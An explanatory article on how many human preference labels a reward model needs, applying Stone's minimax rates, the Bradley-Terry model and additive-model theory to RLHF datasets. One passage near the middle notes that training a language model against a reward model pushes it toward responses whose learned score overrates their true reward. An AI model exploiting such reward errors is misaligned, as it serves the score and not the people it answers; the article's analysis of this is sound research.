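# Stone's additive-model theory and the number of human preference labels a reward model needs

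## How a reward model is learned from comparisons, and what counts as enough labels

A reward model is a function that scores a response to a prompt, with higher scores for responses that people prefer. AI developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect many of these choices, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores to train a language model or to select the best of several drafts. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

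Human judgements cost money, so developers want to know in advance how many preference labels a reward model needs. Statisticians have studied a closely related problem for decades. In papers published between 1980 and 1994, Charles Stone worked out how fast any method can learn an unknown smooth function from noisy data. Learning can be slow when the function has many variables, but it is much faster when the function is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on one variable. A reward model typically has thousands of input variables. To work out how many labels it needs, and how much of the answer follows from Stone's theorems, we first have to define "enough", and there are at least four possible definitions.

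### From choices to a score

A preference label records one judgement of which of two responses to a prompt is better, and $n$ is the number of labels. MultiPref, a dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. The training set in *EnGRICH* (2026) has 60,000 pairs covering general assistance, mathematics, code, safety and writing. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, one of the datasets used in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), has 170,000 dialogues, each ending with two responses and one label.

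Counting labels takes some care. MultiPref has four separate judgements for each pair, about 42,000 in total, and roughly 26% of them are ties, which the *ResponseRank* experiments discard. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, but they share a prompt and a labeller, so they are much less informative than 36 independent pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Most of the theory assumes independent labels, so the number of pairs can overstate how much information a dataset contains.

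A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. A language model represents text internally as a long list of numbers called an embedding. In the standard design described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the new layer is a "score head", which multiplies each number in the embedding at the response's last token by a weight and sums the results into a single score. Training normally adjusts the rest of the language model along with these weights. Theorists tend to simplify this. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) hold the embedding fixed as a point with $d$ coordinates between 0 and 1, where $d$ is the input dimension, and treat the reward as an unknown function of that point.

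A reward model has to learn a function from embeddings to rewards because a preference dataset has too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Sun and colleagues point out that separate scores work well for public leaderboards of chatbots, one of which ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. The only way to learn about one response is therefore to use the labels on other responses with similar embeddings, which works only if similar embeddings have similar rewards.

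### The Bradley-Terry model

The link between scores and choices is almost always the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets the probability that a person prefers the first at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose two responses have rewards of 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 would choose the first response. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing the first response equal the reward gap.

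The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, so less probable choices produce a larger loss. If the first response scores 1 higher than the second, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose the first and 1.31 when they chose the second. Training searches for the scores with the smallest average loss, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

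Sun and colleagues describe one set of assumptions about annotators behind the formula. Every response has a true reward, each annotator adds a private bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. If the difference is normally distributed, the result is the older Thurstone model, which has a slightly different curve. Real annotators can deviate from both models, sometimes in ways that no single reward function can represent.

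### Only differences count

Adding 100 to both rewards in the example makes them 101.2 and 100.2, but the gap is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the general case by replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)+c(x)$, where $c$ is any function of the prompt alone. The $c(x)$ term cancels from every difference, so we cannot distinguish the two rewards using labels that compare responses to the same prompt, however many we collect.

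This causes a developer few problems. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that two rewards differing by a function of the prompt lead to the same best policy in the usual form of RLHF training. (A policy is a rule for producing responses, in practice the language model itself.) However, a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first response is better, and the error in a raw score is undefined until someone fixes the constant. OpenAI's researchers shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) requires the rewards of all available responses to a prompt to sum to zero.

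Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probability depends on the gap between two rewards but not on the zero point. Doubling both rewards in the example raises the gap from 1 to 2 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, a difference that would be detectable with enough labels.

### Four ways to be close enough

The most demanding standard is the squared error of reward differences. Each pair of responses has a reward gap under the true reward $r^*$ and another under the learned reward $\hat r$. The error is the squared difference between these two gaps, averaged over pairs. If it is small, the model has the sizes of the gaps right as well as their signs.

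Excess log-loss is the model's average loss on fresh pairs, computed as in training, minus the loss the true reward would incur. People's choices are random, so even the true reward has a positive loss, which averages 0.58 for pairs with a gap of 1. Subtracting it leaves a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the real ones. A model may assign almost no probability to a choice someone makes, so excess log-loss can be infinite, and Sun and colleagues therefore cap it in their theorem.

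A developer may care only about the share of pairs ranked correctly. Sun and colleagues argue that correct ranking is often enough, because any increasing transformation of the true reward leaves the best draft in first place. They also suspect that it is easier to achieve than accurate probabilities. Experimenters usually check the ranking against human labels, which are noisy, so even a perfect reward model would agree with only 73% of labels on pairs with a gap of 1. The reward models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of the choices of other labellers. Label noise could explain some of the disagreement, so the first figure doesn't show that the models ranked 28% of pairs wrongly.

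The last measure is regret, which is closest to what the reward model is for. Luo and colleagues define it for a decision-maker who always picks the response with the highest learned reward. Regret is the true reward of the best available response minus the true reward of the one picked, averaged over prompts.

These standards give different results even on a single pair of responses. The table compares three reward models that learn different gaps for a pair whose true gap is 1.

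| Learned gap | Squared error | Excess log-loss | Ranked correctly | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | yes | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1.21 | 0.14 | no | 1 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.27 | yes | 0 |

The model with a learned gap of 3 is by far the worst on the first two measures and perfect on the other two. The models with gaps of 0.1 and −0.1 have nearly the same scores but lead to opposite choices. So the claim "50,000 labels are enough" is meaningless unless it specifies which measure is meant and how low its value must be.

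The columns are connected in one direction, because error in the learned reward limits regret. If the learned reward scores the chosen response at least as high as the truly best one, the true gap between them is at most the error in the learned gap. Average regret is therefore at most the root-mean-square error in the learned gap on such pairs. Luo and colleagues prove a general bound that raises the mean squared error to the power one third instead of one half, which is a weaker guarantee when errors are small. Error on these pairs may be hard to measure from the labels, because a response chosen for its high learned reward often scores well only because the model overrates it, and nobody may have labelled anything like it. The experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly show that ranking accuracy correlates with regret, but that the correlation can weaken when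 the test prompts differ from those on which developers later use the model.

How many labels are enough also depends on how the reward model is used. Picking the best of several drafts depends only on the order of the scores. RLHF training usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model, which makes the size of the gaps between scores matter too, so even a perfect ranking is not enough. In the formula for the best policy in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the reward is divided by the strength of that penalty, so a reward model whose gaps are all three times too large would act like a correct one with a third of the penalty.

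### Smoothness and speed

Stone's theorems concern the regression function $E(Y \mid X = x)$, which is the average of a noisy outcome $Y$ at each input $x$. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (Stone, 1980) explicitly covers yes-or-no outcomes, for which the average is the probability of a yes, as long as that probability is bounded away from 0 and 1.

A preference label is a yes-or-no record of whether the first of two responses to a prompt won. The regression function takes the prompt and both responses as input and gives the probability that the first response wins. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes explicit that this probability exists whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true. Because we never observe the reward, even with noise, a regression theorem applies to it only after the probability is converted to log-odds.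 This conversion magnifies errors more when the probability is close to 0 or 1. An error of 0.01 in the probability shifts the estimated reward gap by 0.04 near a probability of 0.5 and by about 0.2 near 0.95.

Learning from neighbours requires that the function not jump about, and Hölder smoothness, written $\beta$, measures how well-behaved it is. Let $k$ be the largest whole number below $\beta$. A function has smoothness $\beta$ if its derivatives up to order $k$ exist and are bounded, and if the derivatives of order $k$ change by no more than a constant times $\text{distance}^{\beta-k}$ between any two points. (Luo and colleagues use a version that differs slightly when $\beta$ is a whole number.)

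A function with $\beta = 1$ is like a mountain ridge with limited steepness, which can have sharp peaks and creases but no cliffs. If the steepest slope is 1, guessing that the height 0.1 away is the same as at a known point gives an error of at most 0.1. For $\beta = 2$, the slope must also change gradually, so there are no sharp peaks or creases. Extending the local slope in a straight line over the same distance then gives an error of at most 0.005, if the curvature is at most 1. Each observation of a smoother function therefore helps predict values over a wider neighbourhood. Whether rewards are smooth in this sense is an empirical question. One wrong digit can ruin a mathematical answer while barely changing its embedding, and a reward with many such abrupt changes would be rough.

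The rate of convergence is how quickly the error shrinks as the number of labels $n$ grows. If the error falls like $n^{-a}$, then $a$ is the rate exponent, and the squared error falls like $n^{-2a}$. With $a = 1/2$, the usual exponent when the input can take only finitely many values, halving the error takes four times as many labels. With $a = 1/10$, it takes 1,024 times as many.

The minimax rate is the best exponent that any method can guarantee over a whole class of functions, with each method judged by the function on which it does worst. Stone calls a rate optimal only if some method provably achieves it and provably no method can beat it. Stone's *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982) gives the exponent for the error over a whole region as $\beta/(2\beta+d)$, where $\beta$ is the smoothness of the function. This exponent shrinks as the input dimension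 $d$ grows. It describes the hardest functions in the class, so a particular reward function may be much easier to learn.

### Two questions about labels

"How many labels does a reward model need?" is really two questions. One is how the error falls as $n$ grows, and its answer is an exponent. The other is how many labels bring the error down to a stated level, and for that the exponent is not sufficient. If the error is $C n^{-a}$ for some constant $C$, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes

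$$n = (C/\varepsilon)^{1/a}$$

labels. Take $a = 1/4$ and a target of 0.1. With $C = 1$ the answer is 10,000 labels, about the number of pairs in MultiPref. With $C = 2$ it is 160,000, close to the size of Anthropic's dataset. Stone's theorems fix the exponent for a given class of functions and leave $C$ open, and here a factor of two in $C$ multiplies the labelling bill by sixteen.

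## Stone's rate for smooth functions and the label counts it implies

The exponent $\beta/(2\beta+d)$ rests on two papers. In 1980 Stone found the fastest rate at which any method can learn a smooth function at a single point, and in 1982 Stone proved that the same rate holds for the average error over a whole region. The minimax rate for the squared error is therefore

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

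The amount of data needed for a given accuracy rises very rapidly with $d$, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. When $d$ is the length of a language model's embedding, the formula gives label counts too large for anyone to collect. Whether those counts apply to real reward models depends on the theorems' assumptions and how their proofs work.

### What the theorems assume

The data are $n$ independent pairs, each with an input $X$ and a noisy outcome $Y$. On the region of interest, the density of the inputs must lie between two positive constants, so the amount of data in each small patch is roughly proportional to the patch's size. Stone remarks that if the density drops to zero at a point, the rate probably cannot be achieved there. The noise variance must also lie between two positive constants, which for preference labels means that no winning probability comes too close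 to 0 or 1.

Preference datasets fit these assumptions poorly. Pairs taken from one ranking are not independent, and the embeddings of real text fill only a small part of the space of possible embeddings. The theorems also describe the limit in which $n$ goes to infinity while $d$ stays fixed. The datasets described earlier are far from that limit. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a common length for mid-sized language models, they have between 3 and 42 labels per coordinate.

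The theorems apply to the winning probability, which depends on two responses and so has about twice as many input coordinates as a reward. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this doubling. The reward gap is a natural parameter, and *Minimaxity and Efficiency in Exponential Family Regression* (2025) describes minimax results for natural parameters as much less developed than those for averages. In the rest of this section, $d$ is the length of one embedding, and the function is any smooth function of that embedding.

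### Averaging over neighbours

We can get the rate from a simple method. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. We divide the cube into $h^{-d}$ cells of width $h$, so each cell contains about $nh^d$ of the $n$ labels. In each cell, we estimate the function by the average outcome.

This average is wrong for two reasons. One is that the function varies within the cell. If its slope is limited ($\beta = 1$), its values in the cell differ by at most a constant times $h$. For a smoother function we can fit a low-degree polynomial in each cell instead of taking an average, and what the polynomial misses is at most a constant times $h^\beta$. This error is the bias, and its square is of order $h^{2\beta}$. The other reason is noise. An average of $N$ independent outcomes has a variance proportional to $1/N$, which here means $1/(nh^d)$. Leaving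 out the constants,

$$\text{squared error} \approx h^{2\beta} + \frac{1}{nh^d}.$$

Wider cells contain more labels but blur the function more. The sum is smallest, up to a constant, when the two terms are equal, which happens when $h^{2\beta+d} = 1/n$, or $h = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$. Substituting this width into either term gives $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$.

The lecture notes *Nonparametric Regression* treat the case of one variable with $M$ cells. The squared error is of order $1/M^2 + M/n$, so the best $M$ grows like $n^{1/3}$ and the squared error falls like $n^{-2/3}$. With 1,000 labels and all constants equal to one, the best choice is 10 cells of 100 labels each, and both terms are 0.01. With ten variables and the same 1,000 labels, the best cell width is $1000^{-1/12}$, or about 0.56, and both terms rise to about 0.32. Each cell then spans more than half of the cube in every direction,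 so points in the same cell may hardly resemble each other.

Stone's own method uses a moving cell instead of fixed ones. It estimates the function at a point by fitting a polynomial, by least squares, to the labels within a distance of about $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$. Choosing that distance and the degree of the polynomial requires knowing $\beta$. Earlier results typically assumed that the density of the inputs was smooth, but Stone's method does not require this.

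So far the error has been an average over the region. For the largest error anywhere in the region, Stone gives the slightly slower rate

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The logarithm appears because the largest error is the error in the worst cell, and among many cells, a few will have unusually misleading labels. For $\beta = 2$, $d = 1$ and a target of 0.1, it raises the count from 316 labels to about 2,500. The largest error matters for a reward model because it limits regret even when the model overrates the top-scoring response. If no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the regret is at most $2\varepsilon$.

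### Bumps that the labels cannot reveal

Stone showed that no method can beat simple averaging. He did this by constructing two functions that no method can reliably tell apart.

The tallest bump of width $h$ that the smoothness assumption allows has height about $h^\beta$. If we add such a bump to any smooth function, about $nh^d$ labels fall on it. Each label carries evidence proportional to the squared height, $h^{2\beta}$, so the total evidence is of order $nh^{2\beta+d}$. If $h = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, this total stays constant as $n$ grows, and any rule for deciding whether the bump is there fails with at least some fixed probability. An estimate that was always accurate to within half the bump's height would always show whether the bump is there, so no estimate can be that accurate. The height $h^\beta$ equals $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, which is the error that averaging achieves.

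Suppose people have no preference between two kinds of response, so the first wins half the time, and we have 1,000 labels spread over one variable. A bump of width 0.1 with a slope of at most 1 reaches a height of 0.05, which raises the winning probability from 0.50 to 0.55 at its peak and by 0.025 on average. About 100 labels fall on the bump. We expect 50 wins among them without the bump and 52.5 with it. Chance alone moves the number of wins by about 5 in either direction, so the labels are nearly useless for deciding whether the bump exists.

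One bump settles the error at one point. For the average error over a region, we can give every cell its own bump, present or absent, so that 100 cells yield $2^{100}$ different functions. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, turned this kind of counting into a general rule. Let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the largest number of functions in the class that all differ from each other by at least $\varepsilon$. The minimax error is then, up to a constant, the $\varepsilon$ that solves

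$$n\varepsilon^2 = \log N(\varepsilon).$$

Their version for regression assumes normally distributed noise. Bumps of height $\varepsilon$ have width $\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$, so $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ of them fit, and $\log N(\varepsilon)$ is of that order. Solving for $n$ gives the same rate, $\varepsilon^{-2-d/\beta}$. The rule also explains the curse of dimensionality. A class of smooth functions in many variables contains an enormous number of distinct functions, and the labels have to supply enough information to pick out one.

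Better annotators would not solve the problem. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, consider the case where every observation gives the function's exact value. Given any $n$ sampled points, let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest one. Both $f$ and $-f$ are zero at every sampled point, so the data are the same for both. In many dimensions, most of the cube is far from every sampled point, so the two functions differ by a lot over most of it. For functions whose value changes by no more than the largest change in any coordinate, Krieg and Ullrich prove that guaranteeing an average error of $\varepsilon$, for $\varepsilon$ below 1/8, requires at least $(1/(8\varepsilon))^d$ exact values. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 5 billion values for $d = 100$ and more than $10^{396}$ for $d = 4096$. The bound has an explicit constant, so it applies to finite datasets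 and not only in the limit of infinite data.

### The label counts

With this exponent and $C = 1$, the earlier formula for the number of labels becomes

$$n = \varepsilon^{-(2\beta+d)/\beta} = \varepsilon^{-2} \times \varepsilon^{-d/\beta}.$$

The first factor in the product is the number of labels needed to average out the noise in one cell, and the second is the number of cells. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each cell needs 100 labels regardless of $d$, so the total grows rapidly with $d$ only because the number of cells does.

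The table sets $\beta = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and all constants to one. This error target is fairly lenient. If the function is a winning probability, an error of 0.1 is the difference between 50% and 60%.

| Input dimension $d$ | Cells | Labels for an error of 0.1 | Factor by which $n$ must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 316 | 5.7 |
| 10 | $10^5$ | $10^7$ | 128 |
| 100 | $10^{50}$ | $10^{52}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ |
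| 4096 | $10^{2048}$ | $10^{2050}$ | about $10^{617}$ |

Each extra coordinate multiplies the number of labels needed by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so 100 coordinates multiply it by $10^{50}$, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. That many labels would be impossible to collect, and real embeddings have far more than 100 coordinates.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) inverts the formula to find the dimension at which the required number of samples exceeds a given number. With the same settings as the table, MultiPref's 10,461 pairs are enough for four coordinates, EnGRICH's 60,000 for five, and the 170,000 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset for six. With 4,096 coordinates, the formula gives an error of 1 for a single label and 0.994 for 170,000 labels.

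Reward models trained on datasets of this size still predict people's choices far better than chance. The theorem is correct, so real rewards or real embeddings must have some property that makes the problem easier than learning an arbitrary smooth function on a 4,096-dimensional cube.

### What the rate leaves out

The table sets every constant to one, though there is no reason to think the true values are one. *Deep Quantile Regression* (2021) writes the rate as $C_d\,n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ to show that the constant depends on the dimension. Zhu (2021), in *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions*, reports that researchers studying average error over a region do not try to derive the constants, because it is so difficult.

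Setting the constants to one probably makes the label counts too low at large $d$. For $\beta = 2$, the polynomial in each cell is linear and has $d+1$ coefficients, so with 4,096 coordinates the 100 labels in a cell would have to determine 4,097 numbers. For $\beta = 3$, the polynomial is quadratic, with about 8.4 million coefficients. Krieg and Ullrich cite a theorem that if every partial derivative up to order $\beta$ is at most 1, learning the function takes at least $(cd/\varepsilon)^{d/\beta}$ exact values, where $c$ depends only on $\beta$. The count in the table has no $d$ inside the bracket, so it is too low for large enough $d$.

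A rate also doesn't give the error at any particular $n$. Zhu shows that even for functions of one variable, when the noise has variance 1 and $\beta$ is a whole number, the classical rate holds only once $n$ exceeds $\beta^{2\beta+1}$. This threshold is 32 for $\beta = 2$, 2,187 for $\beta = 3$, 262,144 for $\beta = 4$ and about 49 million for $\beta = 5$. Below the threshold, the minimax squared error is of order $\log n/(n \log\log n)$, and assuming more smoothness does not improve it. Zhu advises applied researchers to rely on no more than two degrees of smoothness. Zhu also cites simulations by Marron that show a similar pattern in density estimation. A method designed for less smooth functions had the smaller error at sample sizes from 70 to 10,000, and the method designed for smoother ones did better only at larger sizes. Zhu has only partial results for functions of several variables,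 so they don't give a similar threshold for an embedding.

The most important omission is the difference between the worst function and a typical one. In the proof of the minimax rate, the worst function has a bump that gets narrower and lower as $n$ grows, so it always stays too small to detect reliably. The theorem therefore does not imply that the error on any fixed function falls this slowly. If the reward were a weighted sum of the 4,096 coordinates, ordinary linear regression would have a squared error of about $d/n$, and an error of 0.1 would take roughly 410,000 labels instead of $10^{2050}$. This linear reward belongs to the same smoothness class as the worst function. A developer who knew that the reward was linear could ignore the table, but the labels alone cannot prove that it is linear everywhere, because a linear reward plus a few such bumps would produce nearly identical data.

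Hidden bumps in the true reward are probably not much of a concern if the responses to be scored resemble the labelled ones and the true reward is well behaved. The worst case becomes more relevant once a developer trains a language model against the reward model, because training pushes the language model toward responses with high scores, including those where the learned reward misses a dip in the true reward. This is a reason to take the minimax rate seriously, although the numbers in the table are not forecasts.

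The curse of dimensionality also applies only to learning the whole function. Estimating a single average is much easier because, as Krieg and Ullrich note, the mean of $n$ random observations has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions. With 10,000 fresh labels, a developer can therefore measure how often a finished reward model agrees with people, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, whether there are 4 coordinates or 4,096. This works even where, according to the theory, no feasible number of labels would produce a reward model that is accurate everywhere.

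### Can smoothness rescue the count?

The formula depends on $d/\beta$, so a very smooth reward would need far fewer labels. To use this fact, a developer would have to know $\beta$, and there is no clear way to find it for a reward on text. Any finite set of values at distinct points fits both an infinitely smooth function and a jagged one. There are only finitely many texts of a given maximum length, so even someone who knew the true reward of every one could not deduce $\beta$. The amount the reward changes between neighbouring embeddings does have practical meaning, but it depends on the embedding as well as on people's preferences. If training moves the embeddings of a correct answer and the same answer with one wrong digit further apart, the reward changes more gradually with the embedding, even though nobody's judgement has changed.

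Practitioners usually handle an unknown $\beta$ by cross-validation. They fit models with different amounts of smoothing to some of the labels and keep the one that best predicts the rest. Zhu calls it a conjecture that this finds the best amount of smoothing, and knew of no proof even for the case where $\beta$ is known. But for long embeddings, the exact value of $\beta$ hardly matters. With 4,096 coordinates, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 lowers the number of labels needed from $10^{2050}$ to about $10^{821}$, which is still far too many to collect. Lowering it to 170,000 would require a $\beta$ of about 1,270.

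The smoothness $\beta$ may grow with the dimension $d$. If $\beta = d$, the formula would give $\varepsilon^{-3}$, or 1,000 labels for an error of 0.1 in any dimension. If $\beta$ were infinite, it would give $\varepsilon^{-2}$, or 100 labels for the same error. These numbers are misleading because the constants we set to one also depend on $\beta$ and $d$, and they can reintroduce the curse of dimensionality.

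Krieg and Ullrich present an example, due to Novak and Woźniakowski, about the infinitely smooth functions on the $d$-dimensional cube whose values and partial derivatives of every order are all between −1 and 1. Guessing zero everywhere requires no data and is never off by more than 1. Guaranteeing a smaller error takes at least $2^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ exact function values, which is about $10^{15}$ for $d = 100$ and more than $10^{616}$ for $d = 4096$. The proof groups the coordinates into $d/2$ pairs, adds the two coordinates in each pair, and takes the product of every subset of these sums. There are $2^{d/2}$ such products, and any weighted sum of them is very smooth. With fewer observations than products, some choice of weights gives a function that is zero at every observed point but reaches 1 elsewhere.

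This example concerns the largest error. For average squared error, a similar theorem covers a somewhat bigger class of infinitely smooth functions, and its bound is $2^{\lfloor d/24 \rfloor}$, which is 16 for $d = 100$ and about $10^{51}$ for $d = 4096$. The result also depends on how one limits the derivatives. Krieg and Ullrich describe another class of infinitely smooth functions, with a limit on a weighted sum of the derivatives of each order, for which the curse of dimensionality does not occur. They conclude that smoothness can help, but that the usual smoothness assumptions are a poor basis for learning functions of many variables.

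The same survey includes a case where the exponent alone is misleading. If we bound the derivatives in each coordinate separately, including all the mixed ones, then with exact values the error falls at a rate whose exponent does not depend on $d$. Yet this class contains the infinitely smooth functions from the example, so guaranteeing a largest error below 1 still takes at least $2^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ values. An exponent without $d$ therefore keeps the label count manageable only if the constant does not grow too fast with $d$.

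Changing the learning method cannot help either if we assume only smoothness. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) makes this point about neural networks, deep or shallow, and every other way of approximating a function. The remaining option is to assume something about the function's structure. Liu (2014), in *Nonparametric Regression and White Noise Model*, lists one such question from Stone's 1982 paper: if a function of $d$ variables is a sum of $d$ one-variable functions, can we learn it at the rate for $d = 1$?

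## Why additive and interaction models escape the curse of dimensionality

We can, as Stone proved in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* (1985). The theorem concerns functions of the form

$$f(x) = \mu + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d),$$

where each term depends on one coordinate. Stone estimated the terms with splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly end to end, and showed that the squared error falls like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$. This is the minimax rate for a function of one variable, and the exponent is the same for 4,096 coordinates as for ten. With $\beta = 2$ it is 4/5. Without additivity it would be 2/7 for ten coordinates and about 1/1,000 for 4,096.

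Stone also proposed a broader rule, the heuristic dimensionality reduction principle. It applies to functions that are sums of terms, where each term may depend on several coordinates jointly. The largest number of coordinates in any one term is the interaction order, $d^*$. Under the principle, the best possible squared error falls like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d^*)}$, with $d^*$ in place of $d$. Yatracos (2004), in *Dependence and the Dimensionality Reduction Principle*, calls this a conjecture and lists the settings in which Stone and others later proved it.

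*Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* also gives rates for the slopes of the terms, which are harder to learn than the terms themselves. With $\beta = 2$ and constants of one, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes 316 labels for a single term but 100,000 for its slope. A developer who wants to know how much a small change in one coordinate affects the score therefore needs far more data than one who only wants the score.

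### Why splitting into terms helps

Suppose we know every term except $f_1$. We can subtract the known terms from each outcome, which leaves $f_1(x_1)$ plus noise. Learning $f_1$ is then a one-variable problem, and every label helps, whatever its other coordinates are.

If 1,000 labels are spread evenly over ten coordinates and each coordinate is divided into ten intervals, each interval contains about 100 labels. A cell of the ten-dimensional cube contains $10^{-7}$ labels on average, so nearly all the cells are empty. An additive method can use the labels in each interval instead of relying on the cells, as an unrestricted method must.

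In practice we don't know any of the terms. One way to estimate them is backfitting, which Yin, Chen and Xing (2012) describe in *Group Sparse Additive Models*. It starts with every term at zero. For each coordinate in turn, it subtracts the current estimates of the other terms from the outcomes, smooths the remainder against that coordinate, and keeps the result as the new estimate of that coordinate's term. It repeats this cycle until the estimates stop changing. Studer, Seifert and Gasser (2005) write in *Nonparametric Regression Penalizing Deviations from Additivity* that a version by Mammen, Linton and Nielsen is as accurate in the limit as a method that knows all the other terms in advance.

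Another solution is to fit all the terms at once by least squares, and this gives a quick derivation of the rate. With intervals of width $h$, an additive fit has about $1/h$ adjustable numbers per coordinate, or $d/h$ in total. An unrestricted fit has $h^{-d}$. For ten coordinates and ten intervals, that is 100 numbers against 10 billion. The variance of a least-squares fit is roughly the number of adjustable numbers divided by $n$, and each term also has a squared bias of order $h^{2\beta}$. Leaving out constants,

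$$\text{squared error} \approx d\left(h^{2\beta} + \frac{1}{nh}\right).$$

The best width is $h = n^{-1/(2\beta+1)}$, the same as for one variable, and the error is then $d\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$. For a higher interaction order $d^*$, *Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products in Extended Linear Modeling* (Stone, Hansen and colleagues, 1997) gives the same calculation with $h^{d^*}$ in place of $h$.

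Additivity also weakens Stone's lower bound, the argument that no method can do better. For an unrestricted function, the argument relies on a small bump confined to one cell, where almost no labels fall. An additive function cannot have such a bump, because a bump in $f_1$ raises the whole function at every point whose first coordinate is in the bump's interval, whatever the other nine coordinates are. In the example, 100 labels fall on the bump, so it can go undetected only if it is as low as an undetected bump in a one-variable problem.

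### Telling the terms apart

The labels only let us estimate the sum of the terms. If we add 5 to $f_1$ and subtract 5 from $f_2$, every prediction stays the same. Stone removes this ambiguity by requiring each term to average zero over the data, so the constant $\mu$ is the overall average.

Interactions need a stronger condition, because a function of two coordinates can absorb any function of either one. Stone and colleagues require each interaction term to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its coordinates. Take the product $x_1x_2$, with both coordinates independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It splits into

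$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right) + \left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

The last term is the interaction. It averages to zero over $x_2$ for any fixed $x_1$, and over $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$. When the coordinates are independent, centred terms are uncorrelated, so their squared errors add. The least-squares calculation above relied on this.

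Dependent coordinates bring back some of the ambiguity. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equal in all the data, no centring condition could separate their effects. Stone's condition on the density of the inputs rules this out, because it means that every combination of values occurs. Strong dependence short of equality is still a problem in finite samples. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulated an outcome that depended directly on three variables, and fitted additive models whose terms were small neural networks. The prediction error was 0.528 with the correct three variables, and 0.539 when they replaced one of the three with a different variable that largely determined its value. The two models predict almost equally well but give different explanations of the outcome.

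### Yes-or-no outcomes and interactions

The 1985 theorem is about averages, but for preference labels we want the log-odds. *The dimensionality reduction principle for generalized additive models* (Stone, 1986) extends the theorem to exponential families, a group of noise distributions that includes yes-or-no outcomes. The terms are estimated by maximum likelihood, which for yes-or-no outcomes means minimising the same log-loss that developers use to train reward models. Even if the log-odds aren't exactly additive, the estimate approaches the additive function that fits them best at the one-variable rate.

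The effects of a response's features can be additive in its log-odds of winning without being additive in its probability of winning. If two features each add 1 to the log-odds, starting from even odds, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 with one feature and to 0.88 with both. The first feature adds 0.23 to the probability, and the second adds only 0.15.

This fits the Bradley-Terry model well. If the reward is additive, and the two responses have embeddings $u$ and $v$, the log-odds that the first wins are

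$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left[f_j(u_j) - f_j(v_j)\right],$$

which is an additive function of $2d$ coordinates. We no longer have to estimate a probability and convert it. Stone's theorem would treat the $2d$ terms as unrelated, though only $d$ different functions appear.

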